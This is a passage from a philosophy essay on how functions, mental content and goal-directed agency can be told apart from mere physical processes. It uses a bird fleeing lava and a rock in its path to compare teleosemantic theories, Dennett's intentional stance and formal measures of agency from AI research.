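provided that certain background conditions hold. On this definition, the stone's temperature indicates heat. Dretske held that a state represents only what it has the function of indicating, which it acquires when selection or learning recruits it to indicate something and to cause a movement. The stone's temperature has no such function. But the bird's alarm faces a difficulty if its ancestors were as jumpy as it is. No ancestor's alarm then strictly indicated fire, so selection could not have favoured alarms for doing so.

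Dretske worried about a different problem, that it can be unclear what something has the function of indicating. His example was bacteria that die in oxygen-rich water. They contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and so guide them down to sediment with little oxygen. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. The magnets have then misrepresented something if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Similarly, an alarm that only a glow can trigger might have the function of indicating heat or of indicating the glow.

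In 1986, Dretske suggested that only learning can settle whether a bird's internal state represents fire or just the signs of fire. He argued that if the bird can keep learning new signs, such as smoke, crackling and the calls of other birds, no fixed list of signs explains the state, so it represents the fire itself. Barry Loewer replied that learning stops at death, so the list of signs a creature has learned is complete by then. Dretske later dropped learning as a requirement for having content.

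Millikan started from the systems that use a state, which she called its consumers. The consumer of the bird's alarm is whatever turns the bird and makes it take off. The alarm's content is what had to be true for this system's use of the alarm to help earlier birds. Flying away from a glow helped only if there was dangerous heat on that side, so the alarm means that there is dangerous heat there. The alarm need not have been reliable, as long as it was right often enough for selection to favor it.

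A problem with this account is that the flight's success also depended on many other conditions, such as there being oxygen to breathe and no hawk waiting on the other side. Millikan excludes the oxygen by requiring that the content vary with the state, but it is harder to see how this requirement excludes the absence of a hawk.

Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, also looks at what a state makes its user do. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and respond by running into trees, looking up and looking down, respectively. A call means "eagle" if the response to it is appropriate to eagles, even if clouds and aeroplanes cause most such calls. In general, if R leads a system with end E to produce behaviour B, then R represents the condition under which B brings about E. For the bird, B is flying away from the glow and E is getting out of harmful heat,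 so R represents harmful heat on the side where the glow is.

False alarms can be common on this account because they are cheap. Suppose that an unnecessary flight costs the bird 1 unit and staying near lava costs it 1,000. If p is the probability of lava, then fleeing is worthwhile whenever

1,000p > 1

and therefore whenever p is above 0.001. A well-adapted bird might be wrong nearly 999 times in 1,000. Yet only the rare correct alarms bring any benefit, so Papineau concludes that falsehood is no part of an alarm's function.

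A false state can also succeed by luck. If the bird flees from orange plastic and happens to escape a cat, its alarm was still false, because the alarm's function is to make the bird flee when there is heat. Papineau finds it harder to deal with states that help because they are false, such as an inflated view of one's social standing that makes one more enterprising. He replies that such a belief may have two functions, just as a large earlobe may help with both hearing and cooling, and that its content depends only on its function of guiding action towards what one wants.

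Karen Neander looked at the system that produces the state. A visual system can have the function of responding to something, which means that the thing causes it to enter a certain state. Eyes respond to colour, brightness and movement but cannot respond to danger as such, so selection cannot have favoured them for responding to danger. On her account, the alarm represents something bright and orange on that side. It represents the surface rather than the light that enters the eye, because selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the surface.

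| Theorist | What determines the content | What the bird's alarm is about | Is it a mistake to flee from orange plastic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | What selection or learning recruited the alarm to indicate | Heat or the glow, unless learning settles which | Only if it is about heat |
| Millikan | What had to be true for the alarm to help earlier birds' escape systems | Dangerous heat on that side | Yes |
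| Papineau | What has to be true for flight to achieve the escape system's end | Harmful heat on that side | Yes |
| Neander | What selection favoured the visual system for responding to | Something bright and orange on that side | Not if the plastic looks right |

On Neander's account, a bird that flees from a convincing sheet of plastic sees correctly and is unlucky that the plastic is not hot. The bird could still misrepresent what it sees, for example if brain damage made it react with alarm to green leaves.

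### The frog and the fly

An older and better-known version of this disagreement concerns the frog. A frog flicks its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, which is usually an insect but sometimes a speck of dirt. Jerry Fodor argued that selection cannot determine whether the internal state that triggers this response is about flies or about small, dark, moving things. If the two nearly always went together in the frog's surroundings, a mechanism that helped frogs by detecting one also helped them by detecting the other.

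The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts make a thumping noise whenever they pump, but only the pumping kept earlier animals alive, so only the pumping is a function. This separates functions from side effects but does not settle the frog's case, because neither property was a side effect. Frogs caught food by responding to small, dark, moving things, and the food kept them alive, so both properties helped to spread the mechanism.

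Millikan says the frog's state means frog food, while Neander says it means something small, dark and moving. Nicholas Agar combined the two and proposed small, dark, moving food. Papineau chooses flying insects, based on how biologists divide an animal into parts. A part's specific function is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have. A heart helps to circulate oxygen, but it is still doing its job if oxygen stops circulating because the lungs have failed. Likewise, the frog's prey-catching system has done its job once it has caught an insect, even if the frog then fails to swallow or digest it. The state that guides the system is therefore about insects, not stomach fillers or nutrients.

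Papineau had earlier argued that the frog's state has no determinate content. He changed his mind because of the idea of specific functions, which he took from Neander, who had used it to reach the opposite conclusion.

If frogs had desires, these might settle whether a frog represents insects or nourishment, because it would represent whichever it wanted. But frogs seem to lack a central system that uses information to satisfy desires. Separate visual channels guide a frog's snapping, its avoidance of obstacles and its jumps away from looming threats, and damage to the visual system can disrupt one of these abilities without the others. The bird's alarm would be just as hard to interpret if it only triggered flight.

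Paul Pietroski made the consumer's side look implausible with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some kimu an enjoyable state that red things trigger, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. The mutation spreads only because this happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf about, although a kimu may never have seen one and would walk into a crowd of them towards a red flag. Papineau replies that this seems absurd only if we imagine the kimu also using their vision for other purposes, in which case the state could well represent red. If the state only keeps them away from snorf, it might reasonably be about snorf.

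The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that the rival answers suit different theories. Someone studying how a frog's eye works needs to know which visible features the cells respond to, and the content Neander proposes identifies them. Someone who wants to know why one snap fed the frog and another did not needs to know whether there was an insect there. Letting the content vary with the theory seems acceptable for the frog, and some teleosemanticists are willing to leave the content of its state indeterminate. It would be less acceptable for human thoughts, where believing that there is a fly seems definitely different from believing that there is a dark speck.

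### Original and derived functions

A robot's heat sensor can also misrepresent the temperature, for example by reading 200 °C in a cool room, although selection over generations did not produce the sensor. Its function derives from the engineers who built it to measure heat. Words and maps likewise mean what they do because of how people use and understand them.

Meaning cannot always come from interpretation. If a sentence gets its meaning from a thought, and that thought gets its meaning from another thought that interprets it, the explanation never ends. Papineau stops this regress by treating interpretation as action. The system that makes the bird take off "interprets" the alarm only by producing a response appropriate to heat, and selection determines what the system is for without involving any thought. On this view, the bird's alarm has original content, while the robot's reading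 gets its content only from the engineers' thoughts.

Millikan also uses "derived" for functions that a mechanism passes on to its products within an organism. A chameleon's skin may turn a shade of brown that no chameleon has shown before. The shade still has the function of matching the branch, because selection favoured a mechanism that matches whatever background there is. A honeybee's dance can also point to nectar at a distance and in a direction that no dance has indicated before. The same explanation has to apply to the bird's alarm, which may have to represent heat at an angle and distance that none of the bird's ancestors faced.

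Human thought is much harder for this approach to explain. Papineau's example is the thought that old tables make good toothpicks, which probably nobody had before he wrote it down. Its content can come from its concepts and the system that combines them, but the concept of a toothpick also needs a history of selection, and no gene has spread because of toothpicks. Papineau and others therefore also appeal to selection in learning and culture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the difficulty of explaining sophisticated concepts, such as those of quarks or democracy, as the most serious objection to teleosemantics, though no rival naturalistic theory has explained them either.

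### Rocks on a beach

If learning can create functions, then selection does not require offspring. Garson (2016), in *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, argues that it is enough for some things to last longer than others because of what they do. Roloff discusses Garson's example of an octopus that meets a crab. One connection in the octopus's brain leads to attack and another to retreat. The octopus attacks, the crab hurts it, and the pain weakens the first connection. The second persists because it leads to retreat, so Garson says its function is to cause retreat from crabs.

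But some rocks also outlast others. Justine Kingsbury imagined a beach scattered with hard and soft rocks, where the soft ones wear away first and eventually only the hard ones remain. They remain because they are hard, so their hardness would seem to have the function of resisting erosion. A rock that wore away anyway would then have malfunctioned, and the bird and the rock would both have features that are supposed to keep them going.

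Garson rejects this result because a definition of function should pick out what biologists talk about when they attribute functions, and they do not attribute them to rocks, clouds or hurricanes. A prospector may be disappointed that a rock contains no gold, but nothing has gone wrong with the rock. Pierrick Bourrat asks why we should not give rocks functions and treat them as an uninteresting case.

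Garson's solution is that selection has to take place in a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. Scattered rocks do not, since one rock wears away at the same rate whatever happens to the others. Neander pointed out that rocks in a pile do, because the waves knock them together and the hard ones grind down the soft ones. Garson then required the members to be strongly interconnected. Roloff gives the measure:

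linkage = actual interactions / possible interactions

Ten rocks make 45 possible pairs. If they lie in a row and each rubs only against its neighbours, there are 9 interactions, so the linkage is 9/45, or 0.2. But in a pile of three rocks that all touch, the linkage is 3/3, or 1. Critics also described rocks colliding as they roll down a mountain, and rocks in a tumbling machine, where every rock can hit every other.

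Peter Schulte proposed that the members must also compete, meaning that one improves its own chances by doing something that harms another's. A hard rock that grinds down a soft one does not compete with it, because the hard rock gains nothing by doing so. Garson accepts that the criticism requires a substantive revision of the theory. Roloff objects that requiring competition still does not identify the right groups, since hawks compete in this sense with the birds they eat. The two connections in the octopus's brain also compete with many other things, including whatever competes with the octopus.

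Roloff prefers to keep Millikan's requirement of copying, because selection explains different things with and without it. When selection acts on copies, a trait can become more common because of its effects. When soft rocks wear away, nothing becomes more numerous, and selection explains only why certain rocks are still there. Nearly every property of a rock also lasts as long as the rock does, so it is hard to say that any particular one was selected. Roloff treats functions that come only from persistence as borderline cases at best.

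Copying still does not fully solve the problem of rocks. Garson notes Mark Bedau's argument that clay crystals can probably undergo a form of natural selection, since they grow and break into pieces that grow in turn. Yet nobody thinks that a crystal that fails to split has malfunctioned. Both versions of the theory therefore need a further condition, but it is unclear what that condition should be.

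Other researchers are widening the idea of selection. Dussault and Bouchard (2025), in *Generalized Selected Effects Functions and Ecology*, argue that Garson's theory avoids some of the objections to applying selected effects in ecology. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) gives a general recipe for cumulative selection that covers even a "population" of one thing that does not reproduce. If that counts as selection, then selection does not require interaction between members, and Garson would have to defend such interaction as an extra requirement for functions.

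### The swamp bird

Suppose the chance duplicate of the bird forms in a swamp and flees the lava just as the original would. According to the selected effects theory, the duplicate's wings have no function and its alarm does not represent anything. It would therefore not be mistaken if it fled from orange plastic, and a jammed wing would not be a malfunction.

In 1976, Christopher Boorse used the example of a population of rabbits that came into existence by accident to argue that organs could have functions without a history. Donald Davidson's Swampman, from 1987, is a chance duplicate of Davidson. His friends would notice no difference, but on a teleosemantic theory, as on Davidson's own historical theory, he would have no beliefs. Many people find this incredible. Some of his thoughts would certainly differ from Davidson's, since he could not remember a childhood he never had, just as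 the swamp bird could not remember its nest. But the thought "there is something hot over there" does not seem to depend on the past in that way.

Millikan, Neander and Dretske accept the conclusion, as Papineau once did. Dretske compared Swampman to a duplicate of his old car that a storm randomly assembles in a junkyard. Its "fuel gauge" does not move when the amount of petrol changes. Nobody designed the gauge to do anything, so it cannot have failed, though we might want to call it broken. In real life, complicated parts that work together always have a history of design or selection, so our habit of assigning functions to them is reliable and might mislead us only about imaginary cases.

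The comparison is less convincing for minds than for gauges. If felt experience depends only on an individual's present physical state, the duplicate has the same experiences as the original. The glow then looks orange to it, and looking a certain way seems to be a kind of representation. Dretske avoided this by denying that the duplicate would be conscious. Many people will find that harder to believe than the conclusion he was defending.

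A different defence compares representation to water. Chemists discovered that water is H₂O, and a liquid that looked the same but had a different composition would not be water. If we have similarly discovered that representations have a history of selection, the duplicate's states would only resemble representations. Papineau now uses the comparison more cautiously. He argues that imaginary duplicates do not count against the theory, because all actual representations have such a history. He thinks that if a swampman really appeared, its states would guide it to its ends in the usual way, and teleosemantics would be false. This makes the theory easier to believe, but Papineau also concedes that the duplicate would have what we normally call representations.

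Critics conclude that history was never essential. Flight gets the bird to safety when the alarm is accurate and is wasted when it isn't, and this is as true of the duplicate as of the original. Success semantics, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, defines the truth of beliefs by such patterns, without reference to evolution. Papineau replies that investigators can hardly work out how a complicated system operates without asking what its parts were designed to do, whether by selection or by a watchmaker. He admits that this is a point about practice, not principle.

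One clear advantage of defining function by history is that it accounts for failure. If present abilities determined what counts as a kidney, the duplicate's kidneys would qualify, but those of many people on dialysis would not. Accounts based on present self-maintenance try to cover both the duplicate's organs and failed ones.

Some researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have discussed the same problem. One complaint is that selection explains how things with functions came to exist, but not what it is about them that gives them functions. A duplicate heart pumps just as well. One alternative appeals to compression. Sometimes the shortest program that generates a description of an object has the form

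choose the x that maximises objective(x), subject to certain constraints

If programs of this form are much shorter than others, it is useful to model the object as optimised for that objective, even if it arose by chance. The duplicate's wings would presumably meet this test, because "a good shape for flying" rules out most arrangements of the same material. But we can also compress a description of a rock using the laws and conditions that formed it, so compression alone does not indicate purpose. It also does not obviously explain why a jammed wing is a failure rather than just a poor fit to the model.

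The dispute about rocks affects how long the swamp bird would go without functions. Suppose it burns a foot and learns to avoid glowing things. On Garson's theory, the brain connection that survived this learning could acquire a function at once, because trial-and-error learning is enough. Roloff explains learning by Millikan's derived functions, which come from a mechanism that selection favoured in ancestors. On this account, the swamp bird could not gain functions by learning, because it has no such mechanism. Only its descendants could have them.

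### From function to action

Even for the original bird, a history of selection is not enough for agency. The function of zebra stripes is to deter flies, but the zebra does not do anything by being striped. A heart performs its function with every beat, but few people would call it an agent. If the hardness of beach rocks turned out to have a function, the rocks would still not be doing anything. Selection can therefore explain why something counts as success or failure for the bird, but for the bird to be an agent, flying away must also be something it does.

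The history of selection is also the wrong kind of cause to count as the bird's own contribution. Garson thinks selection explains why stripes occur in a zebra population, but he doubts that it explains why a particular zebra has them. He attributes an individual's stripes to its inheritance and development. The same would hold for this bird's alarm circuit. Its present nerves and muscles get it off the ground, and would do so whatever its ancestors had been like.

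Content makes the theory more relevant to action, because an alarm that represents heat on one side can guide the bird to the other. But a state can have content without that content explaining what the animal does. Dretske stopped requiring learning for a state to have content, but still required it for the content to explain behaviour. On his view, if a bird flies from a glow because an earlier fire singed it, the meaning of its alarm partly explains its flight. The alarm of a bird that flies by instinct may have the same meaning, but that meaning does not explain why the bird flies.

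## Goals as what an observer gains by attributing them

A bird-watcher who sees the lava coming can predict that the bird will fly away without knowing anything about its nerves or ancestry. She only has to assume that it has noticed the lava and wants to avoid the heat. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argues that having beliefs and desires amounts to being reliably predictable in this way across a wide range of behavior. On this view, the chance duplicate of the bird would have goals as soon as it existed, because the same assumption predicts its flight just as well as the original's.

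### Three stances

Dennett distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do, which he calls stances:

- From the physical stance, one finds out what a thing consists of and what is acting on it, and applies the laws of physics. Someone who uses the heat equation to predict when the rock will melt is taking this stance.
- From the design stance, one ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as it should. Anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring, whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The prediction fails if the clock breaks or somebody pumps it full of liquid helium.
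- From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

Applied to the bird, the intentional stance works as follows:

1. Decide to treat the bird as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given what it has been exposed to and what matters to it. A bird facing a glowing flow ought to believe that there is danger on that side.
3. Work out what it ought to want. The usual list includes survival, food and the absence of pain.
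4. Predict that it will do whatever best serves those desires if the beliefs are true.

False beliefs and self-destructive desires need a special explanation. For example, an observer can say that the bird takes orange plastic for fire because the plastic looks like fire from where the bird is.

According to Dennett, the strategy of attributing beliefs and desires works on mammals, birds, fish, insects and even clams. It also works a little on things few people would call believers. For example, we can say that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it "believes" the room is warm enough. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best. If the strategy works on lightning, it needs some limit to keep it from applying to everything.

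### The lectern and the rock

Dennett uses the lectern in his lecture room to test how far one can go in attributing goals. He supposes that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. One could say the same of the rock in the path of the lava.

He answers that the attribution gives us no predictive power we did not already have. We knew the lectern would do nothing, and we chose the belief and the desire to fit that.

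Like the rock, the bird on its eggs stays put as the lava approaches. But attributing a desire to protect the eggs to the bird also lets an observer predict that it would leave an empty nest and would come back if somebody briefly chased it off. Attributing a desire to stay where it is to the rock leads to false predictions, such as that it would try to return if someone carried it ten metres away. An observer could say that the rock now wants to be in the new place, but this is again choosing the desire to fit what happened.

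The benefit of the intentional stance also depends on how hard the alternatives are to use. To predict the bird's escape using physics, an observer would have to follow light into its eyes, signals through its nerves and air over its wings. An observer who takes the intentional stance can ignore nearly all of this and still predict that the bird will end up away from the lava, from almost any starting position. The observer can't predict which way the bird will go round a branch. For the rock, the heat equation is already easy to use, so attributing a goal saves no effort.

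### Real patterns

This difference may seem to reflect only what human observers find difficult. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians so intelligent that they could predict human behaviour particle by particle. They would no more need to attribute beliefs to people than an engineer needs to attribute them to a thermostat. If beliefs exist only where attributing them helps, people would have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view.

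Dennett replies that such Martians would be missing something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares, the Martians can predict the exact movements of his fingers and vocal cords. But he could have placed the same order with countless other movements, with the same effect on the market. Someone who sees only the particles does not see what these movements have in common. Likewise, the bird could pass a branch on either side, or take off with one wingbeat more or less, and still get away.

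He also imagines a prediction contest. A woman answers the telephone, and what she says makes clear that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner and will pick up wine on the way. A human listener predicts that a car will arrive within an hour with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian can reach the same prediction only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the road. Because the Martian lacks the concepts of belief and desire, the human's success would look like magic to him.

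Dennett developed this reply ten years later in *Real Patterns* (1991). According to the website Geometry Matters, his criterion is that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing the data bit by bit, whether or not anybody can find that description. The site illustrates this with six images of 65 kilobytes each, from a clean checkerboard to increasingly noisy versions. The pattern fades gradually, so compression reduces the first five images to 1, 19, 30, 46 and 58 kilobytes but leaves the last at 65.

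As with functions, compression alone does not indicate a purpose, because physical laws compress descriptions of the rock too. The bird has a pattern of goals only if describing it in terms of goals accounts for some of the compression.

Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far Dennett's account is committed to such patterns being real, and proposes a stricter criterion. Under this criterion, a system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can faithfully interpret its physical states as that pattern. This counts against interpretations that need a long list of special assignments from states to meanings.

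### Agents and devices

Researchers have tried to turn the intentional stance into something one can calculate. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two kinds of description. A device description states which output follows which input. An agent description states a goal and assumes that the system usually does what best serves it. If A is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over the possible agents, and D is its probability averaged over the possible devices, then, with even odds at the start,

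P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal is to reach one of the balloons, with some allowance for mistakes. A device follows a table that gives its next move for each of the 24 combinations of its last move and what is in front of it. There are roughly 10^14 possible tables.

When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was favored over the agent description by more than a hundred million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent description was favored by about 900 to one. The agent description was also favored when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because few simple rules would have led it there. When the triangle turned at every wall, the rule "turn when there is a wall in front" explained its path better than a goal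 of avoiding walls did.

In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to another. The agent description was the better one only if it allowed for an occasional change of goal. This partly answers Okasha's point that human action fits the behavioural pattern badly because people change their goals or give up.

The method also explains why the thermostat is a borderline case. Its mechanical description, "heat when the room is too cold", is about as simple as its goal description, "keep the room near the set temperature". AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, has a neural network that chooses good moves by reacting to the board without searching ahead. "It wants to win at Go" is much shorter than a mechanical description of this network, which is a huge list of numbers. There can therefore be a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward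 a purely automatic system, so a bird that escapes by instinct is not ruled out.

The result depends on which descriptions the observer considers, how probable each one seems at the start, and whether computing time counts. If computing time doesn't count, a device description can include a general planning program, so it never needs to be longer than the agent description by more than a fixed amount. This limits how much the intentional stance can shorten the description for an observer with unlimited computing power, like the Martians. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest a version that penalises slow computations.

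### Whether the system would act differently

A rock might be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but nobody would think it was trying to reduce the flow of water. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to argue that actual behaviour is not enough to identify an agent. The rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider, whereas the paper defines agents as systems that would change their policy, or way of choosing, if their actions influenced the world differently.

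In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. Its chances of getting the cheese are

going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

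An experimenter who wants to know whether the mouse is an agent can proceed in three steps:

1. Move the cheese, so that it is usually on the left, and let the mouse find this out over repeated trials. Going left now succeeds 70 per cent of the time, and an agent that wants cheese switches to it.
2. Change the ice instead, so that the mouse usually slips. Going left is again better, and the mouse switches again.
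3. Make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, and change the ice once more. If the mouse no longer responds, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

The last step lets the experimenter distinguish what a system wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means, which partly answers Scheffler's worry about the cat at the mousehole.

The rock in the lava fails the test because changing the consequences of staying put would not change whether it stays. To test the bird, one could make flying lead to danger and walking to safety, then see whether it learns to walk. An experiment on chicks, described later, did something similar with food. The bird must have a chance to learn, because no system can adapt to a change it cannot detect.

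A thermostat also fails this test. If someone rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if heaters worked that way, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. By the same reasoning, a bird with a rigid escape reflex would not be an agent, but the bird together with natural selection might be. They think this helps explain where simple systems get their goal-directedness, though it is an odd result if the original question was whether the bird itself is an agent.

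*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts the definition for AI systems and describes it as functional rather than phenomenal, so a system can meet it without experiencing anything.

### How well a goal predicts a choice

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that the test of adaptation gives only a yes or a no, and that the answer can depend on how the analyst draws the causal model. They propose a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random:

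1. Choose a decision with n options and a candidate goal, expressed as a utility u for each outcome.
2. For each level of success at reaching the goal, find the most random way of choosing that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond the goal and how well it does.
3. Pick the level that best predicts the system's actual choices.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a random guess.

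For a single decision, the second step gives each option d a probability proportional to exp(β·u(d)), where u(d) is the option's expected utility. The number β measures competence. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best option becomes nearly certain. The score in bits is

score = max over β of the average of [log₂ P(choice) − log₂(1/n)]

Suppose that the bird can stay or leave, and that lava is present half the time. Leaving is right when there is lava and staying is right when there isn't. Each right choice has a utility of 1 and each wrong one a utility of 0. The bird chooses correctly 95 per cent of the time in both situations. The best model also gives the right choice a probability of 0.95, which takes a β of about 2.9, and

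score = 0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05 + 1 ≈ 0.71 bits

For a rock that always stays, staying is the right action for survival half the time. Attributing the goal of survival to the rock predicts its behavior no better than a random guess at any value of β, so its score for survival is 0.

If the goal is instead staying put, with a utility of 1 for staying in every situation, a large β predicts the rock's behaviour with certainty, and the rock scores a full bit. The bird scores 0 for this goal, because it stays half the time overall.

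This is a quantitative version of the lectern example. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any system that chooses predictably gets the maximum score if the goal can be about its own actions. They recommend looking at goals about other variables, such as the resulting state of the world. This only partly solves the problem, because that state includes the rock's location, and the rock scores a full bit for staying where it is.

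The rock gets a full bit only because the calculation treats it as having a decision and compares it with something that leaves half the time. If staying is the rock's only option, n is 1 and the score cannot exceed log₂ 1, which is 0. An analyst could equally well treat melting as the decision. The rock melts whenever there is lava and never otherwise, so it would score perfectly, higher than the bird, on the goal of melting exactly when there is lava. The measure does not rule this out. Someone who wants to exclude the rock has to say beforehand what counts as a choice, and defining it by what the system controls from within would bring back questions about the system's internal organisation.

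The score also depends on which situations occur. In a field that lava never reaches, staying is always the right choice for survival, so the rock scores a full bit for that goal. MacDermott and colleagues suggest dealing with such cases by changing the situation, as Kenton and colleagues do, and measuring again. If lava arrives and the rock still stays, it no longer appears to have the goal of surviving.

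Easy goals produce low scores. If the bird can fly in eight directions and seven are safe, always choosing a safe one is worth at most log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits. If only one direction is safe, the maximum is 3 bits. MacDermott and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated world where the goal was to reach certain squares without falling off a cliff. The best policy's score fell from 37.8 with a goal region one square long to 16.8 with one three squares long, and was 18.9 with four. Escaping from lava is therefore stronger evidence of a goal when fewer routes lead to safety.

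A bird that made the wrong choice 95 per cent of the time would also score 0.71, because the measure does not distinguish reaching the goal from systematically avoiding it. Making such scores negative would agree better with Kolchinsky and Wolpert's treatment of the mutant that flies towards the glow.

### Seeing goals too easily

People take the intentional stance without calculating anything, even towards things that have no goals. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short animated film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a small disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened and closed like a door. They asked one group of 34 viewers to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. The others described living beings, mostly people, who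 fought, chased one another and hid.

Infants seem to do something similar. In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues repeatedly showed one-year-olds a small circle that jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle. Then they took the barrier away. In some trials the small circle made the same jump, and in others it went straight across. The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen it many times. Researchers generally interpret longer looking as a sign of surprise. Infants in a control group, who had watched the circle make the same jump when the barrier was not in its way, did not look longer at the jump.

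A follow-up study in 1999 found the effect in infants at nine months but not at six. Gergely and Csibra interpret it as an expectation that things will reach their goals efficiently, which infants could have without any idea of beliefs or desires.

None of the shapes had goals, so viewers' readiness to see goals is poor evidence that goals are present. But the viewers were not simply mistaken. Heider and Simmel had arranged the movements, and "the big triangle chases the small one" describes them much more briefly than a list of positions. The description fails only as a guide to what would have happened if something had been different. For example, the triangle would not have gone around a finger placed on the screen.

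The evolved "animats" in Larissa Albantakis's *A Tale of Two Animats* (2017) are harder to dismiss, because they do respond to their surroundings. These simulated creatures move left and right while blocks fall towards them one at a time, and they have to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Each has a brain of at most eight simple elements: two sensors, two motors and four elements in between. Fifty populations evolved separately for 60,000 generations, and 13 of them produced animats that never made a mistake.

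An observer who assumes that each of these animats is trying to catch the small blocks and avoid the large ones can predict perfectly what it does, even though their brains differ. In six of the 13 populations, the brains had recurrent connections, which allow signals to loop back. In others, signals went only one way, from the sensors towards the motors.

Albantakis uses integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, to argue that this difference matters. In this theory, a set of elements forms a single entity only if every part both affects the rest and is affected by it. The theory measures this with Φ, which is roughly the information lost by cutting the system where the cut does least damage. Without loops, Φ is zero, and the brain is just a one-way chain of switches. By this standard, some animats behave as if they had a goal but contain no single entity that could have one.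 She concludes that the reason they look like agents "lies within ourselves".

The conclusion depends on accepting that agency requires causal unity. The experiment doesn't support that requirement by itself, and a follower of Dennett could take the identical performance as a sign that the wiring is irrelevant. Albantakis also doesn't claim that the animats with loops have goals of their own, since their brains are far too simple. She reports that a harder task, which required more memory, led to more integrated brains. Complex purposeful behaviour may therefore be some evidence of unity in evolved creatures, even though simple behaviour is not.

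### Whether agency depends on the observer

If having goals just means being worth describing in terms of goals, the same bird could be an agent for a bird-watcher and not for a Martian. Dennett agrees that this would be intolerable but denies that it follows. People can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact. Two rival interpretations of a person may sometimes work equally well. He thinks there is then no further fact about which is right, but it is still an objective fact that they work equally well.

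This also avoids the regress that worried Barandiaran and colleagues, in which every agent needs another agent to observe it. The pattern in the bird's behaviour would exist even if nobody observed it.

The forum essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* concludes that people should stop debating whether AI systems will "be agents" and instead ask how much sense it makes, given the available information, to treat a particular system as one. Agency still comes in degrees on this view, but the answer depends on what information is available, which makes it less objective than Dennett wanted.

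Dennett's reply succeeds against the charge that goals are fictions. Once someone has fixed the options, the situations and the goal, the bird's score of 0.71 and the rock's score of 0 are matters of fact. He explains less well why those were the right things to fix. He does argue that the choice narrows as systems become more complex. A thermostat's mechanism could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing about it makes its states concern heat. If we add eyes, ears and the ability to buy fuel and check the windows for draughts, it fits fewer other settings. The bird, with its many senses and many uses for them, already fits very few.

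A harder problem is that an observer may predict behaviour by attributing goals and still not know whose goals they are. Imagine a puppet bird on invisible strings, worked by someone who can see the lava. It flies away from the lava, avoids branches and learns new routes, so it would pass every behavioural test the real bird passes. We would naturally say that the puppet wants nothing and that the puppeteer wants to save it. An observer would have to follow the strings to find out where the control comes from.

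## Whether computation marks the difference

A real bird's brain works out where to fly, but nothing inside the rock or a puppet on strings works out how it will move. A natural proposal is therefore that the bird is an agent because it computes. A more specific version is that an agent considers several possible actions, predicts their results and picks the one that best satisfies its preferences.

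The proposal depends on what it takes to implement a computation. On the simplest account, a system implements a computation if the system's states correspond to the computation's steps. In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that a rock meets this condition for every computation of a certain simple kind.

### Putnam's rock

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's argument before criticising it. A finite-state automaton has a limited number of states and rules that fix which state follows which. Consider one with two states, A and B, in which each state always leads to the other. If it starts in A, it runs ABAB. A rock can run the same sequence:

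1. Choose a period, say four minutes. Putnam assumes that the rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep affecting it.
2. Let s1 be the set of all the exact states that the rock passes through in the first minute, and define s2, s3 and s4 in the same way for the other minutes.
3. Define A as "s1 or s3" and B as "s2 or s4".
4. The rock passes through s1, s2, s3 and s4 in turn, so by these definitions it has run ABAB.

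Nothing in these steps depends on the choice of automaton. Suppose that the rock is heating up in lava, with made-up temperatures. An observer can label its states as steps in an escape:

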